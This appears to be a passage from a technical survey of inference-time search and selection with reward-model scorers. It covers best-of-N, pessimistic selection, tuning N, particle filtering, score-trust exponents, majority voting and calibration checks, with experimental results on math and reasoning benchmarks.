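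If scores lie between 0 and 1, the program returns any given answer at most about 1/β times as often as the policy produces it. If β is 0.1 and the policy produces a badly overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts, the program returns that answer at most about once in 1,000 runs. Best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time. Because the 1/β limit doesn't depend on N, the guarantee for pessimism doesn't get worse as N grows.

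A well-chosen β keeps the loss from the scorer's errors to the order of √(ε²/p), where p is the probability that the policy solves the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only samples and their scores can guarantee a much smaller loss. Developers usually don't know p and ε, which they would need to choose β this well.

In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini wrote 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single answer, using the best β found for each scorer:

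| Scorer | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism kept the weakest scorer from doing harm but didn't make it useful, and it didn't help the two best scorers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a newer pessimistic method whose accuracy on GSM8K kept rising as N increased, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

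A simpler approach is to choose the right N, the number of samples from which the scorer picks the best. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. For example, suppose an answer's true reward equals its score percentile, except that answers scoring in the top 2% are worthless. The expected true reward is then 0.48 for one sample, peaks at 0.74 for seven, and falls to 0.26 for 64.

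Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this peak from one sample of answers with known true rewards. It doesn't need a new experiment for each N, because N changes only how likely an answer at each score percentile is to be chosen. HedgeTune can also tune t in a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(t × score). At the best t, the scores and true rewards of the answers the rule returns are uncorrelated. If they were still positively correlated, raising t would help.

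In one test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer wrong about only the top 5% of scores. The softer rule then produced 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test with 800 prompts, tuning also avoided the decline. When a scorer's ratings consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was not to select.

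One tuned setting has to serve every prompt, but Huang and colleagues warn that the safe N may differ between prompts. The theorems also cover only answers that the policy writes without guidance. In a search with a shared scorer, that scorer has already selected the candidates over several rounds, so a developer would have to tune the settings on the output of the whole search.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) calculates the remaining loss exactly for scorers that only accept or reject. This loss depends on the difference between the rates at which the scorer accepts correct and wrong answers, and if the rates are equal, no amount of sampling helps.

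### Drawing prefixes at random

Beam search treats its scores as exact, so it drops a prefix that misses the cutoff by even 0.001. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) instead uses particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. The policy adds a step to each of N prefixes, and the scorer rates each extended prefix. The program then samples N prefixes from this set with replacement, with probability proportional to exp(score).

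If four prefixes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a beam of two always drops the last two. Particle filtering that uses the scores directly as softmax logits draws the four with probabilities of 33%, 29%, 22% and 16%. In four draws, the prefix that scored 0.5 has a 63% chance of being picked at least once, and the one that scored 0.2 has a 51% chance. A promising prefix whose score is too low by chance therefore often survives to the next step.

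Puri and colleagues' algorithm still accumulates errors that persist along a branch, because it uses the full score again at every step. If the scorer overrates one branch by 0.2 at each of ten steps, repeated selection favours that branch by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The sequential Monte Carlo described earlier corrects for a prefix's previous score when it weights the next one.

Resampling also loses variety, even when every score is equal. Drawing 32 times with replacement from 32 different prefixes leaves about 20 different ones on average, and the loss repeats at each step. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) identifies this loss as a weakness of particle filtering and adds a step to preserve variety.

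Puri and colleagues report that on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, accuracy rose 4 to 16 times faster as the budget grew than it did under deterministic search. But in experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a related form of sequential Monte Carlo with 25 particles averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks, while a score-weighted vote over 25 unguided answers averaged 59.4%. Yu, Li and Wang found that nearly random selection kept more valid prefixes than top-score selection, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from variety alone.

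### How strongly to trust the scores

Fadeeva and colleagues' search, which accepts or rejects one proposed step at a time, has an explicit setting for trust. It raises each score to a power α before using it as an acceptance probability. With α = 0 the scores have no effect, and larger values favour high scores more strongly. The same power magnifies the scorer's errors:

| α | Advantage of a score of 0.9 over 0.6 | Advantage from a 10% overestimate | Average accuracy |
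|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 59.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 times | 1.6 times | 61.9% |
| 10 | 58 times | 2.6 times | 63.1% |
| 20 | 3,325 times | 6.7 times | 62.5% |

The accuracies are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same five benchmarks. Fadeeva and colleagues also bound the effect on whole answers. If every answer's log score is within δ of its correct value, the total variation distance between the actual and intended distributions is at most tanh(αδ/2). For δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.46 at α = 10.

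In practice the search can't follow the scores as closely as the table suggests, because it proposes at most five versions of each step and can do no better than the best of them. It rejected all five at 46% of steps with α = 1 and at 71% with α = 20.

The full method uses a step-correctness scorer and a predictor of later success, but it works with either one alone. At α = 10, average accuracy was 61.8% with only the correctness scorer, 62.4% with only the success predictor and 63.1% with both. A single scorer therefore kept most of the benefit. However, the scorer only guided the search here, and an unweighted vote chose the answer.

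The best α is uncertain. In a smaller test, with 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, values of 3 to 5 generally did better than 10. A developer would need labelled problems from the actual task to choose α. No value of α can correct a scorer that ranks wrong steps above right ones.

### Letting the answers vote

A majority vote removes the scorer from the final choice and uses a different kind of evidence, the agreement between answers. Fadeeva and colleagues' beam searches, with and without a vote among the five finished answers, had these accuracies, in percent:

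| What guides, what chooses | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Science-QA | Commonsense-QA | Logic puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness, same scorer | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Step correctness, vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Predicted success, same scorer | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Predicted success, vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 |

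The scorers were trained on mathematics. On the science, commonsense and logic questions, beam search with a shared correctness scorer was less accurate than a single unguided answer, but choosing the final answer by voting raised its accuracy above that baseline. The search had evidently found many correct answers that the scorer did not rank highest. On MATH, which matched the scorers' training subject, voting made little difference and slightly lowered accuracy with the success predictor.

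Weighting the votes by the scores brings back some useful information and some of the errors. With 25 unguided answers, a weighted vote averaged 59.4% and a plain vote 56.2%, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues' value-guided search also used a weighted vote successfully. But the weighted vote was wrong and the plain vote right on a ScienceQA question about whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". Two sampled answers correctly chose yes but scored only 0.001 and 0.074, while a wrong answer scored 0.416. The two correct answers had poor reasoning, so their low scores were reasonable as measures of step correctness but badly wrong as predictions of the final result.

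A vote is weaker evidence when the answers share most of their text. Fadeeva and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus the average overlap between finished solutions. On MATH, it was 0.49 for unguided answers, 0.28 for their search with α = 5, and 0.15 for beam search with the correctness scorer. If all five beams descend from one misread line, they may all give the same wrong answer. Voting also requires final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work directly for proofs or essays.

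### Three checks on a small labelled set

A developer can use about 100 problems with known answers to check a shared scorer for its main faults. The first two checks below are inferences from the theory rather than tested procedures. The third has a precedent in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

**Consistency.** One can check the scorer without an answer key by having the policy finish a prefix 16 times and comparing the prefix's score with the scorer's average score for the finished answers. The two should match if the scores are meant to be expected rewards. If the finished answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard error of 0.1, so a small gap on one prefix could be chance. Averaging the gaps over 100 prefixes from different problems shows whether the scorer systematically overrates or underrates prefixes relative to answers.

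Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average, so it also helps to average the squared gaps. Sampling noise adds about 0.4²/16 = 0.01 to this figure, and anything beyond that is inconsistency. Suppose a prefix scores 0.7 but its completions average 0.4. The developer can use the answer key to find out which number is wrong. If 40% of the completions are correct, the prefix score is too high, and the developer could score completions instead or use a search that can backtrack, such as VGB. If 70% are correct, the scorer is underrating finished answers. A scorer can also pass this check while being wrong in both roles, because the check only tests whether its prefix scores match its scores for finished answers.

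To check calibration at each depth, one can group the prefixes by the number of steps written and compare each group's average score with the share of its completions that are correct. Using one prefix per problem at each depth keeps the results independent. With 100 problems and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 0.05, small enough to detect an offset of 0.15 between the average score and the share correct. An offset that changes with depth would mislead a tree search that compares short prefixes with long ones, but not a beam search, which compares prefixes of the same length. The simplest fix is to subtract each depth's offset from the scores at that depth.

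Joo and Klabjan assume that errors don't grow with depth, and this check would test that assumption for a particular scorer. The developer should repeat the check on the prefixes that the search keeps, since a scorer can be right on average over the policy's prefixes and still overrate the selected ones. But good calibration may not raise accuracy. In Golowich and colleagues' experiments, searches using scorers closer to the true values did not find more correct answers.

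To measure selection bias, one can plot the winning candidate's average score and true success rate against the number of candidates, N. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for the OASST scorer on GSM8K and found that the winners' scores kept rising while their accuracy rose and then fell. If the scores are probabilities, any gap at N = 1 is ordinary miscalibration, and any growth in the gap comes from selection. For scores on an arbitrary scale, only the accuracy curve has a clear meaning.

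For best-of-N, one batch of M answers per problem is enough for every N up to M. If no scores tie, the answer with the k-th lowest score wins a random group of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 64 answers and N = 16, for example, the top-scored answer wins a quarter of the time. For a guided search, the developer has to run the whole search again at each budget, because the scores also determine which answers exist.

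If the developer chooses the N with the highest measured accuracy, that accuracy will tend to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing N on half of the problems and measuring accuracy on the other half.
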